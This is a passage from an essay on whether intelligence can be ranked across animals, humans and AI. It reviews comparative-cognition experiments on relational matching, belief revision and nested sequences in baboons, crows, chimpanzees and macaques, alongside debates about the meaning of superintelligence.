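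I don't think this would lead anyone to rank a rock above a chess champion. With any ordinary programming language as the reference, the measure would probably rank most things sensibly.

 The comparison with worms needs more than an order, though. It needs distances, and those depend heavily on the weights.

### The ladder of species

Biologists also object to putting animals on one scale. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that psychologists were arranging living animals on a ladder, with fish near the bottom, then rats, cats and monkeys, and humans at the top, as if each were a stage on the way to the next. Rats are not descended from any living fish; the two share a distant ancestor, and both have kept evolving since. Comparing a goldfish, a rat and a monkey therefore doesn't show how intelligence developed in our ancestors. Broom (2025), in *One Biology and the Status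 of Humans*, likewise blames the ladder for the mistaken habit of calling some species "higher" and others "lower."

This is a good objection to using living species as a record of history, but it doesn't rule out comparing them. We can rank animals by height even though none is the ancestor of another. Broom accepts that humans are better than most other species at mathematical logic and complex reasoning, and calls these differences of degree. That makes sense only if each of these abilities has its own scale.

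The psychologist Euan Macphail went much further in the 1980s. He proposed that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in general intelligence at all, so that a goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee would be equals, despite their very different numbers of neurons. His reasoning was that an animal can fail a test for many reasons unrelated to intelligence. Perhaps it can't see the test objects clearly, or isn't hungry enough to care about the reward. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. Macphail argued that experimenters had not ruled out explanations like these. He made an exception for humans because of language. (Broom attributes a milder view to him, that vertebrates differ in quantity but not in quality.)

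Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Broom describes a review by Lind and colleagues of experiments in which an animal sees an item, waits, and then has to pick it out again. Across mammals, birds and bees, the review found no evidence that species differed in how long they remembered, and monkeys and apes did no better than the rest. But these experiments test only one kind of memory. The hypothesis is also very hard to refute, since one can nearly always think of another reason why an animal might have failed a test.

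If Macphail was right, intelligence is level from fish through monkeys and then jumps in humans, so there is no steady trend to extend upwards to a superintelligence. That would support a gap below humans, but we can't tell from a single jump whether to expect another. His hypothesis covers only vertebrates, so it doesn't apply to worms.

### Being better at everything

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he points out that nobody has a scientific way to rank even a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He thinks intelligence consists of many abilities, each with its own continuum. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do unaided, but it is much worse than people at other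 things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why adding up the abilities doesn't help. Suppose we list every type of task, decide how much each one matters, and combine the results into an overall score. A system might get 3.56 on this scoring model but would get a very different score on another that is about equally plausible. This is much the same problem as the choice of reference machine, but it arises with ordinary tasks and without deliberate rigging.

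A single scale works better among humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't assume the same pattern elsewhere. A language model can beat the average person on an IQ test without having the other abilities that such a score would suggest in a person. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. The uneven scores of current systems fit that description. In their view, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that a program is stupid, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people are.

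"Smarter than humans" has a meaning even without a single scale, because one mind might be better than another at everything and so rank higher however we weighted the abilities. In the toy case, an agent that masters both environments scores 0.625 on either reference machine, and always scores higher than an agent that masters only one. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works in roughly this way, since it covers "virtually all domains of interest."

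Kelly doubts that any such mind will exist. He argues that engineers always face tradeoffs, and that even after 200 years of industry, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. But these predictions about what people will build don't make the concept meaningless. The tradeoff argument also seems weaker for software than for physical machines, because a general program can hand a task to a specialized one.

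The reply does need some limit on which tasks count. Leike and Hutter proved that if we include every computable environment, no agent is better than another in all of them. If two agents would ever act differently, we can construct an environment that rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. For example, a worm would outdo Einstein in a world that rewarded only what the worm would do. The phrase "domains of interest" excludes worlds like that, which seems reasonable. But we still have to decide what is of interest, and people don't beat animals at everything even in the real world. Bats interpret sonar better than we do, at least until we use equipment.

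A mind that is better at everything ranks higher on the scale, but we still don't know how much higher. For example, if a worm masters neither of two toy environments, a person masters only the first, and a machine masters both, we can rank the three but don't know how far apart they are.

| Reference machine | Worm | Person | Machine | Person's lead over the worm | Machine's lead over the person |
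|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment K = 1, second K = 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| First environment K = 3, second K = 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The order is the same in both rows. But in the first row the person is four times as far above the worm as the machine is above the person, and in the second row that ratio is reversed. So whether the machine is "as far above us as we are above worms" depends on the weights, and anyone who uses the phrase as a statement about distance has to justify their weights. The scores also don't show whether the person could master the second environment with more time or a pencil, which we would need to know to call the difference one of kind.

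Solé and colleagues avoid weights by mapping minds on several axes. The minds form clusters with large empty regions between them. For systems without brains, Solé and colleagues attribute these regions mostly to accidents of evolution, energy limits, and what researchers have happened to build so far. The regions may therefore not separate different kinds of mind, and a system that falls between two clusters could still turn up.

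### What researchers call intelligent

Another approach is to ask people who study minds and machines which things they consider intelligent. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed such researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, and received 303 complete responses from researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Most respondents worked at universities, mainly in Europe and North America.

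One question was "Which of the following [entities] would you consider intelligent?" The options included average human adults, cats, ants, amoebas, chatbots based on language models such as ChatGPT, and several other kinds of machine. Almost all of the 299 people who answered chose humans. Cats and ants both got more votes than the chatbots, which got more than amoebas or any other kind of machine.

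Respondents also answered one question about whether they agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and another about future systems based on similar technology.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems will be intelligent | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

Opinions varied with seniority. About 56% of students considered the current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not.

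More researchers applied the word "intelligent" to ants than to programs that can write an essay. But the question asked for a yes or a no, so the order shows how many people apply the word to each thing, not how intelligent they think it is. If everyone agreed that cats are only just intelligent, cats would still get 100% of the votes. Some respondents objected to the format and said that intelligence is a spectrum. One called the idea of ranking people and other beings by intelligence abhorrent.

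The survey is decent evidence about how researchers use the word "intelligence". More than 80% considered generalization, adaptability and reasoning relevant to it, and researchers in different fields largely agreed on which criteria matter. They are still far from having an agreed scale, since 62% said we have no adequate test of intelligence. But we can't infer from usage what an ant or a chatbot can do, let alone what it could never learn. The answers about machines are also two years old and concern systems much weaker than today's.

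## Experiments on abstract relations in animals

Instead of relying on researchers' opinions about which animals are intelligent, we can find out what animals can learn by trying to teach them. Penn and colleagues reviewed many such attempts in *Darwin's mistake*, including experiments on maps, social rank and tools. They concluded that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, but that only humans reason about relations between relations and about the roles that things play in them. They wrote that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of such reasoning in animals, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has found it. If they are right, there is a gap between human and animal intelligence.

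### Relations, roles and symbols

An animal can see that one ball is larger than another, or that one baboon gives way to another. Penn and colleagues accept that animals learn many such relations and use them flexibly. A scrub jay, for example, remembers what food it hid, where and when, and which other birds were watching.

A relation between relations is harder to understand. A grandmother is the mother of a parent, so understanding the word requires applying the relation "parent of" twice. Baboons can probably tell who is related to whom from how much time animals spend together. But Penn and colleagues found no evidence that any animal understands how "grandmother of" is built from "mother of."

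The other half of the hypothesis concerns roles. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts, but John and Mary have swapped roles. People can think about a role separately from whoever or whatever fills it, so they can form categories such as "lovers" or "tools" whose members don't look alike. According to Penn and colleagues, animals form their categories from features they can observe.

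Penn and colleagues compare the human ability to a physical symbol system, an idea from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Such a system combines separate symbols into larger structures and works on those structures by rules that depend only on how the symbols are arranged. For example, a computer program with the rule that A > B and B > C imply A > C can apply it to heights, prices or dates, because the rule doesn't depend on what the letters stand for. Penn and colleagues think that human minds only approximate such a system, and that animal minds approximate parts of it too. A monkey that can represent A as dominating B can also represent B as dominating A. But they think animals can't treat a role separately from whatever fills it, or reason about the form of a relation regardless of what it relates.

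They call this a functional discontinuity, meaning a break in what minds can do, on top of biological continuity.

Edward Wasserman, a psychologist who had run several of the experiments under review, found it odd that Penn and colleagues say minds differ in kind but also say they differ in how closely they approximate a symbol system (*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, 2008). Penn and colleagues replied that relational abilities evolved along a continuum, and that there would be no significant discontinuity if every organism that had ever lived were still alive.

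This reply seems to concede a lot. If everyone between 150 and 190 centimeters tall disappeared, the remaining people would fall into two separate groups, but height would still be a matter of degree. Extinction can leave a large gap between living species in the same way. The difference would be one of kind only if animals completely lacked some capacity. Penn and colleagues make that stronger claim about some capacities, such as separating a role from whoever fills it, so those are the capacities to examine.

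### Same and different

Most of the experiments use one of two tasks. In the same-different task, the animal sees two items and has to give one response if they are the same and another if they are different. In relational matching, it sees a sample pair and has to choose between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB, not CD. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH, not JJ. The right pair contains nothing that appeared in the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same picture again.

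The psychologist David Premack reported in 1983 that only chimpanzees with language training could do either same-different tasks or relational matching. But by 2008, parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons had all passed same-different tasks with two items. Chimpanzees with no language training but some experience with symbolic tokens had passed relational matching with pairs, as had three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training. Baboons had passed a version with three or four items in each sample, and pigeons had passed one with sixteen.

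These animals appeared to be judging whether two relations were the same, which is a relation between relations. But Penn and colleagues argue that an animal can pass both tasks without understanding sameness as a relation.

### How to match pairs by measuring variety

Their explanation is that the animal measures how varied each display is. It might do relational matching as follows:

1. Look at the sample and get a rough impression of how much the items in it vary.
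2. Get the same kind of impression of each of the two choices.
3. If the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety. If it has a lot, choose the display with a lot.

An animal that does this reduces each display to a single quantity, and by the last step it no longer needs to know which items were in the display or how they were related. Penn and colleagues call this "chunking", a term they borrowed from the psychologist Graeme Halford.

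We can put a number on variety with entropy, a measure from information theory. Suppose someone picks an icon from the display at random and you have to work out which kind it is by asking yes-or-no questions. Entropy is roughly the average number of questions you need if you ask them well. If all the icons are identical, you need none. If there are two different icons, you need one question. With sixteen different icons you need four, because each question can halve the number of possibilities from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. In general, if each kind of icon makes up a proportion p of the display:

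entropy in bits = the sum, over all kinds of icon, of −p × log₂(p)

| Display | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Sixteen identical icons | 0 bits |
| Fifteen identical icons and one odd one | about 0.34 bits |
| Two different icons | 1 bit |
| Eight icons of one kind and eight of another | 1 bit |
| Sixteen different icons | 4 bits |

A person who has the ordinary concept of "all the same" puts only the first row in that category, because a single odd icon rules a row out. An animal that instead judges rows by how varied their icons are should treat the second row as much more like the first than the last.

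*Discriminating the relation between relations* (Fagot, Wasserman and Young, 2001) tested whether two baboons and two people could match displays by the relation between their pictures. Each display had sixteen pictures, either all the same or all different. The baboons learned to choose the display with the same relation as the sample, and could still do it with new pictures.

Then the experimenters reduced the sample from sixteen pictures to two. This made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. This is roughly what we would expect if the baboons were measuring variety. Two identical pictures have an entropy of 0, just like sixteen identical ones, but two different pictures have an entropy of only 1 bit, and the baboons had learned to expect 4.

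Entropy isn't a perfect model of this. The choice displays had 0 and 4 bits, and 1 bit is closer to 0, so a baboon that always chose the display nearest in entropy would have been wrong every time instead of guessing. But the lopsided result is hard to explain if the baboons simply had our concept of "different." In a related study, *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)* (2001), Wasserman, Fagot and Young found that entropy described baboons' same-different choices better than several rival measures. Tests with blurred and misaligned icons suggested that the baboons weren't just responding to how orderly the display looked.

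The experiment tested two baboons and two people, so we can't say much about how individuals vary within either species. Fagot and colleagues also drew a milder conclusion than Penn and colleagues later did. Fagot's group thought that baboons can discriminate the relation between relations, that measuring variety may be the basis of the concepts "same" and "different," and that people may add further processes to this measuring.

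### Other evidence for the hypothesis

Baboons also seem to have trouble applying "same" across different tasks. In a study by Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair, baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and separately learned to sort objects into food and not food. They then had to combine these skills by treating two foods as "same" even if they looked different. On average, they needed another 14,576 trials before they got 80% right with new objects. Someone who already understood what the two kinds of sameness have in common would need very few trials.

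The best candidate for true analogy in an animal was Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. She seemed to understand that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also did well with analogies between geometric shapes, but more careful tests in 2001 showed that she was counting how many features changed. If one pair differed in color and shape and another in size and shading, she treated the differences as equivalent because each pair differed in two features. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, with Sarah or any other animal.

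Daniel Povinelli, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, gave chimpanzees pairs of balls that looked identical but had very different weights. The chimpanzees learned to sort them into "heavy" and "light" containers. They had also seen that some balls knocked an apple loose when rolled down a ramp and others did not. When they had to choose a ball to get the apple, they picked the heavy one no more often than the light one, even though they could still sort the balls by weight. Penn and colleagues think that chimpanzees can feel that a ball is hard to lift, but don't have the idea of weight as an unseen cause of what happens at the bottom of the ramp.

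Wasserman complained that Penn and colleagues rejected every positive result without saying what would count as one. They responded with seventeen proposed experiments, several of which seem like good tests. In one, an animal watches someone open a box by pressing three buttons in the order 2-1-3. It then gets a different box, which opens if the animal pulls three bolts in the same order. In another version, the demonstrator sets three switches up, down, down, and the animal has to turn three knobs left, right, right. An animal couldn't solve either task by measuring variety. To succeed across many pairs of boxes, it would have to notice that the parts play corresponding roles, which Penn and colleagues think no animal can do.

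### Crows that nobody trained on the task

The most striking results since then came from two hooded crows in Moscow. For *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first trained the crows only to match things that had the same color, shape or number of items. They then mixed relational matching trials, which used pairs, in with the familiar ones. On the relational trials the crows got mealworms whichever pair they chose, so they couldn't learn the right answer from the rewards.

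Each crow had three sets of sessions, with pairs that differed in size, shape or color. Over the first session of each set, the two crows together chose correctly on 56 of 72 relational trials, where guessing would give about 36. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary matching they had been trained to do. *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, by Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, later reported the same ability in Amazon parrots that also had no training on relational matching.

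Critics raised practical objections to the crow experiment. Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, suggest that the crows may have heard or smelled the live mealworms. This might have helped in training, when only one cup had worms, but it can't explain the crows' choices in the relational trials, when both cups did. A better objection is that an experimenter listened from behind a screen to judge which cup a crow chose, and the crow paper reports no check by a second observer.

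Penn and colleagues had raised the more serious problem seven years earlier. A crow could match pairs by their variety, measured as entropy, which is 0 for an identical pair and 1 for a different pair. The psychologist Jennifer Vonk, who had run the experiment with orangutans and a gorilla, similarly suggested that the crows may have noticed only whether a card had one color or two.

Experiments with pairs alone probably cannot settle this. Two items show no variety only when they are the same, so an animal that measures variety will give the same answers as one that understands sameness. Larger displays can distinguish the two abilities, as they did for the baboons. Smirnova and colleagues themselves warned against assuming that crows process the pairs as people do.

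Dymond and Stewart think that even perfect relational matching would fall short of human analogy, because people can relate things that have no visible relation. If you tell a child that Mr. X is taller than Mr. Y and ask who is smaller, the child will say Mr. Y without having seen either man. In a 1982 experiment, rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children learned to choose a certain color when they saw lines at a certain angle. When the experimenters reversed the task and showed the color first, the children chose the right lines without further training, but the monkeys and baboons didn't. A sea lion later seemed to do something similar after training with many examples, but by 2016 nobody had repeated that result.

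### Children fail too

Children under five usually fail relational matching, even when an experimenter tells them after each choice whether they were right. In *Why Would 'Same' Go With 'Same'?*, Kroupin and Carey explained the rule to three-, four- and five-year-olds, and all three groups then succeeded. The three-year-olds could evidently represent "same" and "different" and compare them, but hadn't realized that the experimenter wanted them to. Failing the task therefore doesn't prove that a mind lacks the concept of sameness.

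Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)*, apply the same idea to animals. Two cards can go together in many ways, and a subject who expects color or shape to matter may never consider the relation between the items on each card. Kroupin and Carey argue that training studies rule out a lack of capacity as the reason crows, parrots, four-year-olds and others fail at relational matching. Learning to match by color or number may have drawn the crows' attention to sameness, after which they matched pairs by relation without trouble.

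This point also applies to the variety account. If comparing variety is easy enough for a pigeon, three-year-olds should be able to do it too, and that would be enough to pass when the task uses pairs. Three-year-olds still fail, so a subject can fail this task despite having every ability it needs to pass.

Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie, who also commented on *Darwin's mistake*, agree that relational ability is central to what makes humans different, but they give language a much larger role. They think that people are born with some relational ability, which helps them learn language, and that words for relations then improve their relational thinking. For example, three-year-olds do much better at relational matching if the experimenter calls the identical pairs "doubles," or even uses a made-up word. Gentner and Christie also studied deaf children in Turkey who had no access to a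 sign language and had invented their own signs. These children didn't seem to have consistent signs for spatial relations. When matching positions in two sets of shelves, they did substantially worse than hearing children who had scored the same on an easier version of the task.

Penn and colleagues object that some people who have lost almost all their grammar after a brain injury can still reason about causes and about other people's thoughts. This does little to undermine Gentner and Christie's claim, which is that language helps people acquire relational concepts, not that they have to use it every time they think. Gentner and colleagues later reviewed work on humans and chimpanzees in *Learning same and different relations* (2021), where they describe the two species as differing in degree, with significant parallels in how they develop relational insight. If that is right, an ape fails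 partly because it has never learned words for relations, and education explains part of the apparent gap between the species.

Graeme Halford has a different explanation, based on how many things a mind has to relate at the same time. "Larger than" relates two things. If Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, working out that Abe is taller than Charles requires keeping three people in order. A proportion such as 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6 relates four things, which is about as many as Halford thinks an adult can manage at once. An animal that can relate fewer things at once would do well on simple relations and fail on complex ones.

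On this view, a gradual increase in the number of slots could produce a threshold change. Going from two slots to three is a small step, but it would allow a whole class of inferences that were impossible before. We can also imagine a machine with more slots than we have. Whether it could make inferences that we can't depends on whether we can make up for missing slots by writing things down, the same problem that came up with Turing's clerk.

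Halford also sees signs of relational reasoning in experiments that people don't usually interpret that way. In one classic procedure, a monkey chooses between two objects, one of which always has food under it, and then gets a new pair for the next problem. After hundreds of problems, some primates need only one try to learn where the food is in a new pair. If the first object they try has no food, they choose the other one next, although they have never been rewarded for choosing it. Halford suggests that they have learned a relation with two slots, "food" and "no food," and fit each new pair into it. But a simpler rule, "switch if you lose," would produce the same behavior.

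### Apes that change their minds

The best recent evidence comes from chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food and gave the chimpanzees conflicting clues about where it was. Hearing something rattle in a box was a weak clue, and seeing the food was a strong one. The chimpanzees mostly stuck with their first choice when the second clue was weaker, and switched when it was stronger.

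Any animal that only adds up clues could do this. A more interesting experiment is in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a talk abstract that describes four studies. Twenty-two chimpanzees first chose a location because they heard a rattle there, or because they saw what looked like food through blurry glass. Then the experimenter undercut the clue by taking out a stone that could have made the noise, or by revealing that the "food" was a picture of an apple. In the control conditions, the experimenter revealed something that left the clue intact, such as a leaf, which couldn't have made the rattle. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the clue had been undercut than in the control conditions, and the effect was similar for sight and sound.

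The stone shows only that the rattle was a bad reason to expect food here, not that the food is somewhere else. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* distinguishes evidence about the world from evidence about whether one's evidence is any good, and the stone seems to be the second sort. Responding selectively to such evidence isn't trivial. Another recent study, *Nonverbal Rationality?*, found that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs reacted to an unreliable source, but not selectively.

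These results probably don't meet the standard that Penn and colleagues set, though they come closer than relational matching does. A chimpanzee that thinks "that clue was no good" is reasoning about the relation between a clue and what it indicates. But a chimpanzee might only think "there's a stone in that box," expect less food there, and try the other one. It would need to understand that things in boxes make noises, but it wouldn't need to think about evidence. The effect appeared for both sight and sound, which supports the relational reading because the noise and the picture have little in common perceptually. Penn and colleagues ask for more, however: systematic success across many cases where the roles correspond and the appearances conflict.

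In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says the behavior is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the study, thinks humans are still special because "we give and ask for reasons." In Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, she describes rational reasoning as a gradual continuum. Her interpretation is reasonable, but results like these can't show that the continuum has no break further up.

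Other ape studies point in a similar direction. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose one of two cups and were then offered a smaller but certain reward. They were more likely to take it if they hadn't seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, they changed or kept their choice accordingly, as if reasoning that the food was in one cup or the other. National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?* (February 2026) covered experiments in which a bonobo called Kanzi kept track of pretend objects. The psychologist Christine Webb, who wasn't involved, called this "compelling evidence" that bonobos understand pretending. But Kanzi was a single animal with a very unusual education in symbols, so we don't know how many other bonobos could do the same. Pretending might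 matter more for the hypothesis than another success at matching pairs, because an animal that treats an empty cup as if it had juice in it would be separating a role from the thing that fills it, at least in a simple way.

### What a failed test can prove

A single failure can't establish a difference in kind, because no experimenter can offer unlimited time or every kind of help. If Bovet and Vauclair had stopped after 10,000 extra trials, they might well have reported that baboons can't learn that two foods are "the same." Three-year-olds would look incapable of relational matching if nobody had thought to explain the rule to them.

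Comparisons between species are also rarely fair. One commentator on *Darwin's mistake* objected that psychologists compare caged chimpanzees with children from suburban homes, even though chimpanzees do worse on cognitive tests the longer they live in cages. Wasserman pointed out that we don't know which early experiences lead to relational thought in humans, so we can't yet test whether the same experiences would produce it in animals.

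Successes can also mislead. About a century ago a chimpanzee called Basso appeared to do arithmetic by picking out cards with the right numbers on them. When the psychologist Karl Marbe asked her trainer to think of wrong answers, Basso picked those instead. The trainer was looking at the card he had in mind without realizing it, and Basso was choosing whichever card he looked at.

A failure is much more informative when the animal passes a closely matched task that differs only in the relation it has to understand. Povinelli's chimpanzees could feel the difference in weight between the two balls, remembered it, and cared enough about rewards to sort the balls correctly. So poor eyesight, boredom or not noticing the weight can't easily explain why they chose at random in the ramp task. This is decent evidence that those chimpanzees didn't connect weight with what a ball can knock over, though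 they might have done so after 14,000 more trials or a childhood spent playing with ramps.

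## Experiments on nested structure in sequences, shapes and calls

Besides the ability to reason about relations between relations, animals may lack hierarchical thought, which builds structures inside structures, like a clause within a clause or a repeat of a repeat. In "the dog the cat scratched barked," the clause "the cat scratched" sits inside "the dog barked." If people can nest structures to any depth and animals can't nest them at all, the two differ in kind. This is hard to test because there are several ways to produce a nested pattern without grasping that it is nested.

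### Patterns as short programs

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, proposed that people remember a pattern as a short mental program that would reproduce it. Such a program can contain an instruction to repeat something, and what it repeats can itself be a repeat. One of their examples is:

Repeat2[Repeat2(A) Repeat2(B)] = AABBAABB

Repeat2(A) gives AA and Repeat2(B) gives BB, which together make AABB. The outer instruction then produces AABB twice. A less regular row of eight letters, such as ABBBABAA, has fewer repeats, so it needs a longer program.

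One can calculate this length, unlike Legg and Hutter's K. Dehaene and colleagues use a language with only a few instructions, so they can find the shortest program for a pattern by listing all programs up to a certain length.

If they are right, how well people remember a pattern should depend on the length of the program, not just the number of items. In one experiment, people watched eight locations light up one after another around an octagon. Most people can remember only five or six unrelated locations, and participants got irregular orders wrong more than half the time. They did much better when the locations traced a zigzag or two squares, and they could often predict the rest after seeing the first three to five. Preschoolers could do this too, as could Munduruku adults in the Amazon with little or no schooling.

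Another experiment used rows of 16 sounds of two kinds, such as AABBABABAABBABAB. People were slower and less accurate at noticing a wrong sound in rows with longer programs. Program length predicted their speed and accuracy better than several other measures, including entropy, the measure of variety that had described baboons' same-different choices well.

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch makes the related claim that people readily infer tree structures, with parts inside larger parts, from flat rows of items, and that most other species find this difficult or impossible. He calls this tendency "dendrophilia." Dehaene and colleagues agree, but they don't think a single faculty is responsible. When they scanned people's brains during the octagon task, the areas that usually handle language were inactive, while areas involved in arithmetic were active. So they don't think language is the source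 of everything else that is special about human thought.

Macaques never learned the eight-location sequences. After thousands of trials they could reproduce sequences of up to four locations, but they found four neighboring locations no easier to remember than four scattered ones. People of every age found the neighboring locations much easier. This difference is more informative than the macaques' low scores, because they had learned the task and still got no benefit from the pattern. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledge a few contrary results in macaques and say a firmer conclusion would require more experiments, including some with chimpanzees.

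### Finding the odd shape

Shapes make a fairer test in one respect, because everything stays on the screen and the animal has little to remember. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that some of the same researchers had published in 2021. Subjects saw six four-sided shapes and had to pick the odd one out. Five differed only in size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner in the wrong place. People chose wrongly less than 5% of the time when the five were squares or rectangles, but more than 40% of the time when they were irregular. Preschoolers also did better with regular shapes, as did Himba adults in Namibia with no formal schooling.

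Twenty baboons had learned to touch the odd one out among pictures of flowers, patches of color and so on, but unlike humans, they found squares no easier than irregular shapes, even after a lot of practice. A neural network built for ordinary object recognition predicted the baboons' errors well. To explain the human errors, the researchers needed a model that counted exact properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

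The human advantage doesn't come from seeing square objects throughout life. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) gave raised outlines of the shapes to nine adults who had been blind from birth. These adults also did better with regular shapes, and the effect was larger than in blindfolded sighted people.

Two carrion crows also showed this effect, which had seemed uniquely human. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained the crows to peck the odd item among six, such as a crescent among stars, and then showed them sets of four-sided shapes for the first time. Over the first 60 of these trials, one crow chose correctly 48.3% of the time and the other 56.7%, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.

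Those scores show only that the crows could spot an odd four-sided shape. But in several hundred trials with each of five shapes, both birds tended to do better the more regular the shape was. This trend was already there in the first half of the testing, so it probably didn't result from learning during the trials.

The crows had an easier test than the baboons. Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner of the odd shape by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons. They also trained the crows to a stricter standard, which may have taught them to look more carefully. The larger distortion should make any odd shape easier to find, so it doesn't obviously explain why the crows did best with regular shapes, but it might have revealed a difference that the smaller distortion hid in the baboons. We can't conclude that crows see something in a square that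 baboons miss until baboons have taken the same test.

Even in people, the advantage for regular shapes is only indirect evidence of nesting. The model that explained the human errors just counts a shape's properties, which involves no nesting, although a square can also be described as a program that repeats "draw a side, turn a corner" four times. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues also found that larger neural networks could account for brain signals that the smaller network had failed to explain, so the human advantage may not require a language of symbols.

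### Closing brackets in the right order

Early experiments on nesting in animals mostly used rows such as AABB, in which several sounds of one kind come before the same number of another kind. A listener can recognize these rows just by counting. When researchers later gave people rows with the right number of each kind but the wrong pairs matched, they didn't notice the errors, so they had probably been counting too.

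Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, avoided this problem by using brackets, since each opening bracket has its own partner. They tested American undergraduates, children aged three to five, Tsimane' adults in Bolivia with little schooling, and three rhesus macaques. On each trial, four brackets appeared in random places, and the subject had to touch them in a particular order. Everyone first learned two sequences, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The researchers then mixed in transfer trials with the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which had never appeared together. Any order counted as correct on these trials, so the order each subject chose showed what they had learned from the training.

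Four brackets can be arranged in 24 orders. Only two of these, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], are center-embedded, with one matched pair inside the other, so touching the brackets in random order would produce a center-embedded sequence about 8% of the time.

A subject could learn the training rows without noticing that they were nested. On the ordinal explanation, it remembers roughly where in the row each bracket came. Both inner opening brackets had come second and both inner closing brackets third, so it would touch the two opening brackets first and then guess between the closing ones. Half of its answers would be crossed, as in ( [ ) ]. On the associative explanation, it remembers which bracket came straight after which. It would then tend to touch ) straight after ( and ] straight after [, as it had in training.

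All the human groups gave many more center-embedded answers than crossed ones. The macaques gave 47 center-embedded answers and 50 crossed ones, as the ordinal explanation predicts. They had needed an average of 1,368 trials to learn each training row.

The macaques then learned two more rows. In the next test they gave 49 center-embedded answers and only 19 crossed ones, although one of the three mostly answered [ ]. This looks like progress, but a mixture of the two explanations could account for it:

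1. Touch the two opening brackets, say ( and then [, because opening brackets come early.
2. Touch ], because in training it always came straight after [.
3. Touch ), because it is the only one left.

A monkey can produce the correct answer, ( [ ] ), without any idea of nesting if it remembers which bracket came after which. To rule this out, Ferrigno and colleagues gave the macaques 30 sets of brackets that they had never seen. A macaque called Beyoncé gave 34 center-embedded answers, like ( [ ] ), and 16 crossed ones, like ( [ ) ]. The other two macaques split almost evenly between the two types.

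The best evidence that a monkey can nest brackets is 50 answers from one animal, Beyoncé. But she could have followed a simple rule of touching the opening brackets, then the closing bracket that looked like the one she had just touched, then the remaining bracket. That rule works for any two pairs of brackets but not for three, because two closing brackets remain after the first match.

In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues first gave two carrion crows the same task as the macaques. The crows gave center-embedded answers in 80 of 212 transfer trials and crossed ones in 38, without the extra training that the macaques had needed. The researchers then tested the crows with three pairs, which can be ordered in 720 ways, six of them center-embedded. The crows produced one of these six orders in 579 of 1,343 trials.

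| Subjects | Center-embedded answers | Share | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 224 of 240 | 93% | 8% |
| Tsimane' adults | 157 of 251 | 63% | 8% |
| American children | 217 of 500 | 43% | 8% |
| Macaques, first test | 47 of 180 | 26% | 8% |
| Macaques, after more training | 49 of 200 | 25% | 8% |
| Crows, two pairs | 80 of 212 | 38% | 8% |
| Crows, three pairs | 579 of 1,343 | 43% | under 1% |

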